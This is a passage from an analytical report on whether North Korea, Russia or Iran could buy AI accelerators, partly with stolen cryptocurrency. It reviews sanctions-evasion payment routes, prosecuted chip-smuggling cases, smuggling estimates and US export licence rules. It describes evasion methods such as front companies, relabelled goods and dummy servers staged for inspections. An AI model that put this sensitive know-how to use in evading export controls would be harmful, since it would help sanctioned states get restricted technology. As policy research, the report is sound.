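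Published papers are also a poor guide to North Korea's best equipment, because a military laboratory with smuggled accelerators would have good reason not to mention them. The papers do suggest that civilian researchers at leading institutes had nothing better than the equipment they reported, which would be odd if the country had plenty of good chips.

### How much the missing evidence proves

The lack of a documented purchase is stronger evidence against large clusters than against small ones. A $1 billion order would involve hundreds of servers, several banks and suppliers, and a building with an unusual power supply. Someone renting a single server would leave little more than an account name and some invoices.

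Suppose there was a 50% chance that North Korea had made a large purchase, and a 70% chance that investigators would have exposed such a purchase. Finding nothing would lower the probability of a large purchase to 23%. Suppose a small rental was also 50% likely, but investigators would have exposed it only 10% of the time. Finding nothing would then lower its probability to just 47%. These numbers are made up, but any plausible ones would give a similar contrast.

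Prosecutors charged Rim three years after the first of the hospital attacks, so a purchase made with the Bybit money in 2025 might not become public until 2028. The Binance theft is too recent for us to learn anything from it yet. Governments may also know of purchases they have kept secret to protect their sources.

### How Russia pays for imports

Russia has a different problem from North Korea. It earns far more from oil and gas than its hackers could steal, but many foreign banks refuse to handle its payments. Russian companies therefore use cryptocurrency mainly to pay foreign suppliers from ordinary earnings. Russia legalised such payments for foreign trade in 2024, and its finance minister said in December of that year that companies had begun making them.

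The exchange Garantex was long central to this business. The United States sanctioned it in April 2022, but it kept operating from Moscow. The US Justice Department says it had processed at least $96 billion in transactions by March 2025, when American, German and Finnish authorities took down its websites. Tether froze about $28 million in Garantex's wallets. Customers soon moved to Grinex, an exchange registered in Kyrgyzstan, which the US Treasury sanctioned that August as Garantex's successor.

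Some of those customers recovered their frozen balances in A7A5, a stablecoin pegged to the rouble. A Kyrgyz company issues A7A5 and backs it with deposits at Promsvyazbank, a sanctioned Russian state bank that serves the defence industry. An importer can pay in roubles, receive A7A5, swap it for USDT and send the USDT to a supplier abroad. Tether can freeze USDT but not A7A5, so the importer risks a freeze only briefly, between the swap and the payment. Hardly any foreign supplier wants A7A5 itself, so someone has to keep providing USDT in exchange. The European Union banned transactions in A7A5 in October 2025.

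Chainalysis counted more than $93 billion in A7A5 transfers in the token's first year, but this total doesn't measure how much trade the token paid for. Only about $500 million worth was in circulation, so the average token changed hands nearly 200 times, and much of this was probably trading between a few large accounts.

US prosecutors have linked cryptocurrency payments to purchases of restricted technology. In October 2022 they charged Yury Orekhov and several others with buying American military and dual-use technology, including advanced semiconductors, for Russian customers and paying partly in cryptocurrency. In June 2025 they charged Iurii Gugnin, a Russian living in New York, with moving about $530 million through American banks for foreign clients, many of whom kept money at sanctioned Russian banks. Gugnin's company received most of the money as USDT and paid the clients' suppliers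 in dollars. Prosecutors say he also helped Russian clients obtain sensitive technology, including a server subject to export controls.

The Gugnin case suggests that cryptocurrency can be used to pay a respectable supplier. A company with bank accounts and a plausible business allegedly converted clients' cryptocurrency for a year and a half, at more than $25 million a month. At that rate, a $100 million order of servers could be paid for in about four months. However, Gugnin's clients were mostly using money they had earned in ordinary business, which is easier to explain to a bank than coins on an FBI list.

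### The AI servers that reached Russia

Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, had shipped 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August of that year. The XE9680 holds eight accelerators from Nvidia or AMD, and the servers were worth about $300 million, according to trade records. Many of the servers had come to India from Malaysia. India does not apply Western sanctions on Russia, and the company appears to have broken no Indian law.

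The shipment would have contained nearly 8,900 accelerators. If they were H100s, Russian buyers would have got as much training compute as about 3,900 B300s provide, for $300 million in 2024. Today, a smuggler's customer paying five times the American price would get only 2,500 B300s for $1 billion.

The Russian buyers were able to get the servers because they had a willing intermediary and enough ordinary money. They paid about $270,000 per server, close to the normal price at the time. There was no black-market premium because the intermediary, a trading company in India, a friendly country, bought from the ordinary supply chain. The trade records do not show how the buyers paid the company.

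Russia has imported ordinary chips on a larger scale. Bloomberg calculated from Russian customs data that the country bought more than $1 billion of chips made by American and European companies in the first nine months of 2023, often through traders in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Most were not AI accelerators. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module meant for running AI in robots.

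### Iran's stablecoins

Iran has used cryptocurrency for official trade since at least August 2022, when it announced a first import order worth $10 million. It also takes payment for exports in cryptocurrency. In September 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned two Iranians, saying they had arranged the purchase of more than $100 million in cryptocurrency for Iranian oil sales.

Elliptic reported in January 2026 that Iran's central bank had acquired at least $507 million in USDT, which Elliptic thought the bank probably used to support the Iranian currency and pay for trade. Dollar stablecoins give Iran something like a dollar account that no bank can close, although Tether, which issues USDT, has frozen tens of millions of dollars linked to the central bank.

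In June 2025, hackers hostile to Iran's government took about $90 million from Nobitex, the country's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and sent the coins to addresses that nobody can open. A state that keeps money in cryptocurrency is exposed to the same kind of theft that North Korea commits.

Documented chip shipments to Iran are much smaller than the shipment from India to Russia. In July 2025, US prosecutors charged Bahram Ostovari, an Iranian engineer, with sending computer processors and railway signalling equipment to Iran through front companies in the United Arab Emirates. There is no public record of hundreds of AI servers reaching Iran, or of cryptocurrency paying for a large cluster there.

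### Does North Korea need stolen money to buy compute?

Theft is only one of North Korea's sources of foreign currency, and estimates of its share vary. According to DW's *How crypto heists help North Korea fund its nuclear program*, a UN panel put the share at about half in March 2024, but relied on one unnamed member state. MSMT estimated about a third for 2024. The share fell from the year before because North Korea was earning more from weapons sales and other business with Russia. MSMT valued the stolen coins at the time of the theft, so theft's share of the money North Korea could spend was lower.

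MSMT counted $1.19 billion in North Korean thefts for 2024. If that was a third of the country's foreign currency income that year, the total was about $3.6 billion, and $2.4 billion came from other sources. IT workers brought in $350 million to $800 million of that $2.4 billion.

These figures are hard to reconcile with an estimate, cited by Lee, that North Korea has earned $22 billion since 2022 from supporting Russia's war. That would average over $4.5 billion a year, more than MSMT's figures imply for all of North Korea's foreign currency earnings in 2024. The larger estimate may include oil, weapons and other goods that Russia sent instead of money, or most of the income may have come in 2025 and 2026. The estimate may also be too high, and Lee does not say who made it.

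Even on MSMT's lower figures, North Korea could afford a modest amount of compute without stealing anything. A $100 million purchase would take about 4% of its 2024 foreign income from sources other than theft. A $1 billion purchase would take about 40%, which any government would hesitate to spend on an untested project. Stolen money therefore matters much more for buying a large cluster than for buying a few servers.

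Stolen cryptocurrency is more useful for buying chips than some of what Russia provides to North Korea, because Russia pays partly in goods. MSMT documented shipments of artillery, ballistic missiles and combat vehicles from North Korea to Russia in 2024, and RUSI's *Russia is Now Actively Funding North Korea’s Nuclear Programme* notes that Russia sent air defence systems in return. Payment in goods can still help indirectly. If Russia supplies fuel that North Korea would otherwise have bought, North Korea can spend the money it saves on chips.

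North Korea's armed forces will compete for any spare money. 차 (2025), in *최근 북한의 재래군사력 건설과 동아시아 안보 구도에의 영향*, describes a build-up of conventional weapons that has broadened since 2023. In the first half of 2025 North Korea displayed a new tank, launched two destroyers of about 5,500 tonnes and was building a nuclear-powered submarine to carry missiles. It is unclear whether these weapons work as advertised or have all their key equipment. Finishing them could cost a great deal, and Kim Jong Un can show off tanks and destroyers in public, unlike rented servers.

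On the other hand, compute could help the hackers who bring in the money. MSMT found that North Korean hackers already use chatbots to write more convincing messages to their targets and to develop malicious code. TraderTraitor, the group behind the Bybit theft, has had accounts with ChatGPT and the Chinese service DeepSeek. If better models increased the thefts by even a few per cent, a few million dollars of compute would quickly pay for itself.

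Those accounts also give North Korea less reason to buy chips. Its hackers can use models running on some of the world's largest clusters for the price of a subscription, or free. But the provider can read their requests and close the accounts. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had caught North Korean users debugging code and researching ways to break into computers. If North Korea ran a model on its own servers, no provider could block or report such requests, which is probably its strongest reason to want its own compute.

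Russia could supply that compute directly. Its June 2024 treaty with North Korea lists AI as a field of cooperation. One per cent of the servers in the Indian shipment would be eleven machines worth about $3 million, a very small return for the soldiers and missiles North Korea has sent Russia. Russia could also keep the machines in Moscow and give North Korean engineers remote access. It is less likely to supply a large cluster, because it has trouble getting enough accelerators for itself.

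China has more compute than Russia, and North Koreans who could use it are already there. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimated that 1,000 to 1,500 North Korean IT workers were in China in early 2025 and found that they relied heavily on Chinese infrastructure and banks. One of them could try to rent accelerators under a Chinese name and pay in yuan. That wouldn't require a decision by the Chinese government, though Beijing would have to keep tolerating the workers' presence. There is no public evidence that either Russia or China has given North Korea access to advanced accelerators.

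North Korean hacking units might get AI compute without the country's leaders deciding on a programme. One such unit, Andariel, pays for its servers with ransom money, and organisations that employ North Korean IT workers keep part of the workers' earnings. A unit that wanted a few accelerators could rent them with its own funds, without waiting for the leadership to approve a data centre.

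## How do controlled chips reach barred buyers?

Smugglers usually get AI chips through an ordinary sale. A company in a country with lighter controls orders servers from a normal supplier, says it will use them itself, and then sends them to someone else. In the best-documented cases, the real buyers were in China, and nobody has accused them of paying with stolen money. A North Korean buyer would need a similar intermediary and would also have to hide where its money came from.

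### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people in the largest chip-smuggling case so far, which involved servers worth about $2.5 billion. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but press reports identify it as Supermicro, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. The accused are Wally Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker.

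The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes an alleged scheme to get AI servers into China. Liaw and Chang told executives at a Southeast Asian company ("Company-1" in the indictment) to order servers as if for the company's own use. The manufacturer shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Company-1 and the defendants gave the manufacturer false records showing Company-1 as the end user. The servers held Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips, according to Fortune (2026).

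Company-1 placed the $2.5 billion of orders in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors gave a value for the diverted goods only for a few weeks in spring 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China. But they also state in the indictment that Company-1 had no room to store or use so many servers and that most went to China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes. The Justice Department's account does not describe how the Chinese customers paid.

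When the manufacturer checked on its customer in August 2025, the real servers were gone, and the defendants had allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working copies. Sun and another broker later relabelled some of these copies for an inspection by the US Commerce Department, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and a court has moved his trial to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which has cut ties with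 all three.

The scheme depended on a board member and a manager at the manufacturer, who could help get the orders approved and knew what the compliance staff would want to see. North Korea's IT workers also get jobs at foreign companies, but as remote programmers they can't approve billion-dollar orders.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The smugglers in Operation Gatekeeper, a case that US prosecutors made public in December 2025, bought their chips in the United States. Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company Hao Global exported or tried to export more than 7,000 H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* puts the chips' value at $160 million or more.

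Hsu claimed to be reselling the chips to customers in the United States, Malaysia and Thailand, and allegedly falsified the shipping papers. Prosecutors say a second defendant, Fanyue Gong, had workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", before the chips left the country as generic computer parts. They accuse a third, Benlin Yuan, of helping to invent a story to persuade the authorities to release seized equipment.

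US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei said Hao Global "had virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT (2025). It received more than $50 million from companies and people tied to China, including a logistics firm in Hong Kong. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* adds that Hsu received payments through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. Covering Katy reported that Hao Global paid a supplier in North Carolina about $53 million, roughly what it had received. A shell company with almost no assets could evidently buy tens of millions of dollars' worth of restricted chips from an American supplier.

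Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of the chips reached China, less than a third of what Hsu tried to export. Investigators from the Bureau of Industry and Security seized one shipment in Atlanta in February 2025 because its paperwork was wrong, and an undercover agent later watched workers change labels at a warehouse in New Jersey. Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025, and Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. The charges against Gong and Yuan were unproven when prosecutors announced them.

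### Megaspeed and the Singapore fraud case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has imported far more Nvidia chips than outsiders can account for. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). The Office of Senator Cotton (2025) published a letter describing Megaspeed as a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government, and asking the US Commerce Department to investigate who owns Megaspeed.

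Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, in equipment worth $4.6 billion or more. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites and found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. Epoch AI values the missing 50,000 at around $1.7 billion. Tom's Hardware reported that US officials had also noticed a mismatch between the imports and the data-centre capacity Megaspeed disclosed.

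The missing chips may be in China, but they may also have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China. Renting chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers was generally legal at the time, so the nationality of Megaspeed's customers doesn't show whether the missing chips went to China.

Megaspeed denies breaking export rules (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*). In November 2026 Singapore's home affairs ministry said police had found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, a former director, had made inaccurate declarations about server purchases. The authorities had received little information to work with (Koh, 2026, *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*). The authorities are still investigating the company and six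 other people. There is no public information on how customers paid Megaspeed.

But Singapore has charged five people in another server case, which began with an anonymous tip, according to Fortune (2025). Prosecutors allege that the accused lied to suppliers about where servers would end up, which is fraud in Singapore whether or not it also breaks American export rules. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that the fifth, Shi Bingzhe, received 41 charges in November 2026 over 917 servers. Hess's *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that another, Alan Wei, pleaded not guilty in July to charges that include money laundering.

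The two investigations may overlap. Reporter World's *Nvidia chip network* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Li Ming, one of the accused in the fraud case, played a key role in the network around Megaspeed.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

CNAS (2025) made the first detailed public estimate of how many controlled chips reach barred buyers, putting the number at about 140,000 in 2024. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, those for servers averaged about 1,200 GPUs and those for separate cards about 400, which implied that about 100,000 H100s were on offer. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable, since dealers can advertise chips they don't have.

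Epoch AI combined two estimates of total chip smuggling. The first starts with all alleged diversions through 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this figure to account for false accusations and shipments that never arrived, then raises it to roughly 530,000 by assuming that reporters and investigators find only about a quarter of all smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use a dealer, for a total of about 700,000.

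| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These figures are less independent than they seem. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* bases its smuggling estimate on CNAS's, and Epoch AI's second method borrows CNAS's assumptions about dealers. Epoch AI's first method depends heavily on two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for almost 90% of the alleged diversions, and Megaspeed faces no charges. Epoch AI's detection rate is largely a guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

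Trade statistics are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs offices often disagree about goods that pass through a third country, so some of the $3.2 billion gap may not come from smuggling. The full gap would cover about 94,000 chips at the roughly $34,000 each that Russian buyers paid in the 2024 shipment from India. That is about a fifth of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved by all routes, a plausible share for the most popular route.

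Even the low estimates are large compared with anything North Korea could buy. The $2.4 billion purchase calculated earlier (6,000 B300s) would equal about 2% of Epoch AI's central figure, and the $100 million purchase less than 0.1%, so neither would be noticeable in these statistics.

### Could North Korea, Iran or Russia use the same routes?

North Korea's best opportunity is probably to buy chips in China after someone else has smuggled them in. Reselling restricted American chips is not illegal there, so dealers can advertise. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. One dealer told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A $100 million order for 250 B300s would therefore include a typical number of chips, though its price would be unusual.

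North Korea has already bought goods through Chinese traders, including associates of Sim Hyon Sop and the trader who sold it 2,000 PCs. A dealer who sells smuggled goods is unlikely to question a Chinese customer closely if the customer pays promptly.

If the dealer did find out, the risks would change. A Shenzhen dealer who sells to a Chinese company breaks no Chinese law, but a UN resolution that China voted for in December 2017 bans exports of machinery and electrical equipment, including computers, to North Korea. The maximum prison terms under American law are much the same, since conspiring to violate either the chip controls or the North Korea sanctions can bring 20 years. The greater threat is financial, because the US Treasury can put the dealer on its sanctions list and cut off foreign banks that knowingly handle significant trade with North Korea.

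That risk matters more because dealers have plenty of other customers. Chinese companies want the same chips, and some resellers have already run out. A dealer with eight servers and a queue of Chinese buyers gains nothing by selling to a North Korean buyer at the same price. North Korea would have to pay extra or hide its identity from the dealer.

Competition for older chips might ease. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the US rule allowing licensed H200 sales could let up to a million chips into China. But Chinese regulators have discussed making companies justify each purchase, so far fewer may arrive.

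Large orders are harder to hide. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million purchase of about 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance maker, and the order was big enough that Nvidia insisted on inspecting the installation. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that, according to Nvidia, a group charged with trying to send servers to China through Thailand had repeatedly failed the company's checks and received no GPUs. Nvidia has an interest in saying that its checks work, and the dummy servers suggest that a determined customer can prepare for an inspection. But doing so takes a warehouse, staff and a company that could plausibly own a data centre.

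These methods are not specific to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes the same features in five prosecutions: companies that looked legitimate, transit through Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. Iranian buyers have long used front companies in the United Arab Emirates in a similar way. Supermicro pleaded guilty in 2006 over computer parts that went to Iran.

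Russia has an easier task than Iran or North Korea. No UN embargo bars traders in India, Turkey or the Emirates from selling it servers, and its companies have ordinary export earnings to spend. The Indian route it used in 2024 has probably become riskier for suppliers since Bloomberg exposed it, but Russia can look for another without a hidden network inside China.

It seems realistic for North Korea to buy a few dozen servers from a Chinese dealer, but not thousands of accelerators, unless the Chinese or Russian government protected the purchase. Too few chips are on sale at once for an order that large, and each additional supplier, haulier or technician involved could reveal it.

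### Paying for the servers

The smuggling case with the most financial detail involves EarthMade Computer, a small Californian dealer. In October 2026 the FBI arrested its owner, Greg Lui, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Lui allegedly shipped them through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, using documents that named false end users.

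Kovar (2026) reported in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in the first ten months of 2024. Shipping companies are odd customers for AI servers because they normally move goods that someone else has paid for. In one order, Lui bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $280,000 each. An alleged accomplice later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China.

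Lui is also charged with conspiring to launder money. Under American law, sending money into the country to promote smuggling can count as laundering even if the money was earned legally, so the charge does not mean that anyone stole it.

Prosecutors have not publicly described a chip seller taking cryptocurrency in any of these cases. The only cash they mention went to the workers who relabelled GPUs in New Jersey. But these cases are a poor guide to dealers in Shenzhen, who sell to local customers and rarely appear in American court papers. Some of these dealers may well accept cash or stablecoins. In the Orekhov case, prosecutors say people buying other restricted technology for Russia paid partly in cryptocurrency.

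How clean the money has to look depends on who receives it.

| Payment | Who checks it | What the money has to look like |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden buyer to a broker or dealer in China | Often only the person taking it | Anything the dealer can use |
| Broker to the front company that orders the servers | The front company's bank | Income or investment with a business reason |
| Front company to the server supplier | Both companies' banks and the supplier | Company funds that match the order |
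| Supplier to the chip maker | Their banks | An ordinary trade payment |

Stolen money therefore has to look like ordinary company funds by the time it enters the front company's bank account. Hao Global's funds passed despite a weak cover story, but its backers included a real logistics company, which could presumably show a bank where its income came from. A front company funded by stolen cryptocurrency would have to invent its customers and earnings.

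Chips in stock in Shenzhen are the easiest for North Korea to pay for, because the dealer or a smuggler has already paid the supplier with other money. But to restock, the dealer has to get money to a front company abroad, and may charge more for payment in a form that is hard to use there.

The amount of money is a further difficulty. EarthMade took in nearly $18 million a month. The Binance money might provide $67 million a month over two years, almost four times as much. North Korea could spend more slowly or pay higher prices, but few dealers could take on that much business without attracting attention.

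### Chinese-made accelerators

Chinese chips would avoid many of these obstacles. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI accelerators, sells its Ascend chips in China for yuan, the currency in which underground brokers usually pay North Korea. A buyer would not need an American supplier, false export papers or a bank worried about losing its access to dollars. The US government warned in 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world may break its export rules, but that would do little to deter a buyer already under heavy sanctions.

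The Washington Post reported in 2019, citing leaked documents, that Huawei had secretly helped build and maintain North Korea's commercial mobile network through a Chinese state-owned company. In 2020, US prosecutors accused Huawei of hiding business in Iran and North Korea, and the company pleaded not guilty.

The main obstacle to buying Huawei chips is their scarcity. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, compared with about 6.9 million for the United States. The Institute for Progress expects that even Huawei's peak production will fall well short of demand within China. An order equivalent to the $2.4 billion purchase of 6,000 B300s would take between 4% and 10% of Huawei's 2026 output. Chinese companies would notice if that many chips went missing, and the government would want to know why, because it wants those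 companies to rely on Huawei.

An order matching the $100 million purchase would take less than half a percent, and a reseller might be able to supply it without Huawei's knowledge. But replacing 250 B300s would take between 1,250 and 2,000 Ascend chips, based on the Hudson Institute's estimate that Nvidia's best chips have five to eight times the power of Huawei's. The buyer would also need engineers who could make its models run well on Huawei's software, which fewer people know than Nvidia's.

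Russia is better placed than North Korea to buy Ascend chips in quantity. It trades with China mostly in yuan and roubles, and Chinese firms can sell it civilian electronics without breaking UN sanctions. It would still have to wait behind Huawei's Chinese customers, and Beijing would have to decide that helping Russia was worth giving up some of its own compute.

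## Do export licences stop a hidden buyer with money?

An export licence rule stops a hidden buyer only if someone discovers who the buyer is, or becomes suspicious enough to refuse the sale. Until November 2026, a company in Malaysia or Singapore could order thousands of AI accelerators without any US official reviewing the order, provided the seller knew of no barred owner or customer behind it. Most such orders now need a licence, so officials can examine them before the chips leave. An order from a company in India still needs no licence if nobody discovers the hidden buyer.

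### How a licence requirement works

An exporter decides whether it needs a licence by working out what the product is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose. If any answer triggers a requirement, it applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. When the United States opened a route for selling H200-class chips to China in January 2026, for example, it required buyers to screen their own customers for unauthorised remote use and capped shipments of each product at half the volume sold for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026).

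The product is the easiest part to establish, because the seller can calculate a chip's performance without asking the buyer anything. The regulations put advanced AI chips in category 3A090 and servers that contain them in 4A090. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

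The other answers come largely from the buyer.

| Test | What the exporter has to find out | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Which country the goods are going to | The buyer sends them on after delivery |
| End user | Who will have the goods, and who owns that company | The company's records name someone else as the owner |
| End use | What the user will do with them | The buyer describes a different project, or changes its plans later |

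Many end-use rules apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which the regulations define to include being aware that the use is highly probable and deliberately avoiding the facts. An exporter who ignores the fact that a customer has no staff and no building can't plead ignorance. But one who asks sensible questions and gets consistent, false answers may well lack knowledge in the legal sense. BIS can fine a company for an unlicensed shipment made by honest mistake, whereas a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation.

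BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and organisations that need a licence for items others can buy without one. In September 2025 it extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed entities, but it then suspended the extension until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). An ownership rule works against a subsidiary whose parent appears in company records, but a North Korean front company is unlikely to register a government ministry as its shareholder.

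None of these tests directly concerns where the buyer's money came from. The closest is one of BIS's published warning signs, a customer who offers cash for a very expensive item that buyers would normally finance. A front company that pays by bank transfer would not trigger that warning sign.

### Companies with headquarters in barred countries

Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5 (the arms-embargoed countries), even if the company operates elsewhere. Without this rule, a Chinese company could have bought the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore.

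In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to license chip exports worldwide. The rule moved the headquarters requirement for the most advanced chips into a different part of the regulations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and some exporters asked whether the older headquarters requirement still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that it did. The guidance let genuine data centre operators keep using and servicing chips they already had, until further notice.

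NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it is unclear how many chips Chinese companies bought abroad during that year. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) put the possible gap in enforcement at 18 months and reported that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been one. The officials have a reasonable legal argument, since nobody had repealed the 2023 requirement. But the requirement will not stop many sales if sellers believe the government has suspended it.

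The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises exporters to find out who ultimately owns a customer before shipping. The firm's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* also notes that BIS pointed companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which may mean BIS expects them to review past sales.

The headquarters rule restricts North Korea indirectly, because the brokers and traders who help it are often Chinese, and US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. The Hong Kong companies that paid for goods on behalf of Sim Hyon Sop's network would need a licence to buy AI accelerators anywhere in the world. So North Korea too needs a front company with no visible Chinese parent, and it has fewer people who could set one up.

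### The November 2026 rule

For years BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. It took that position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and repeated it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap by controlling the chips instead of the rental. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

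"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. The number of chips this allows depends on the model.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| Fastest chip that BIS will consider case by case for China | Just under 21,000 | About 570 |
| B300 | About 56,000 | About 210 |

The B300 figure uses the chip's top speed on 4-bit numbers, because the regulations count whichever precision gives the highest TPP. The threshold is therefore about 27 eight-chip B300 servers. The 250 chips that $100 million would buy from smugglers at five times the American price would exceed it, but the seven servers that $3.5 million would rent for a year are only a quarter of it. The threshold matters more to Chinese customers than to North Korean ones, because US sanctions already bar American companies from selling North Korea computing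 services in any quantity.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among its own sites. Morrison Foerster explains that the total counts all "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share work and data as a single whole. A customer who rented smaller amounts from several unconnected companies could stay below the threshold at each one, but would then have trouble training a large model across them.

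The control also applies after delivery. If a data centre later starts serving a D:5 company on this scale, whoever makes the change needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. An exporter also can't avoid the control by building the chips into a foreign-made product. Many US export rules exempt foreign goods that contain only a small share of American parts, but this one doesn't.

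Exporters also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. The rule also restores older licence requirements for three groups of countries, including the United Arab Emirates, a transit point for goods bound for Iran. These destination requirements apply regardless of the 12 million threshold.

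Two main exclusions apply. The data-centre control does not cover commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply to buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as someone files the required reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

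The rule also tightens the checks that chip factories and packaging companies make on designers in countries that need a licence. Without tighter checks, a barred buyer might use a small design company to order its own accelerator from a factory abroad, though that takes years of engineering and would not suit a state that mainly has cash. Finally, the rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

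New sales have needed licences since the rule's first day. The rule gives 90 days to obtain licences only to data centres that were already supplying significant compute to D:5 companies before publication. Press reports differ on this timing. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had the 90 days.

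| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect, including the data-centre control and the licences for five countries |
| 21 December 2026 | Last day for qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving D:5 companies need a licence to continue, or face future export restrictions |

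The December date comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

### An order for 2,000 accelerators

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur orders 250 servers with eight B300s each, for about $138 million at US prices. Its records list a Malaysian businessperson as the owner. The company tells the server maker that it will process medical images for hospitals, and it pays by bank transfer from an account in its own name. But North Korea supplied the money and will use the chips.

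The server maker now has to apply for a licence, whatever it believes about the customer, because the servers are going to Malaysia, one of the five countries. BIS can share the application with the Defense, State and Energy departments, check the names against intelligence that server makers don't have, and send someone to inspect the site. A hospital contractor that needs more than four megawatts of electricity should have a building, a power connection and hospital clients. A company formed last spring would probably fail this review, but an established data centre business with one secret customer among its real ones might pass.

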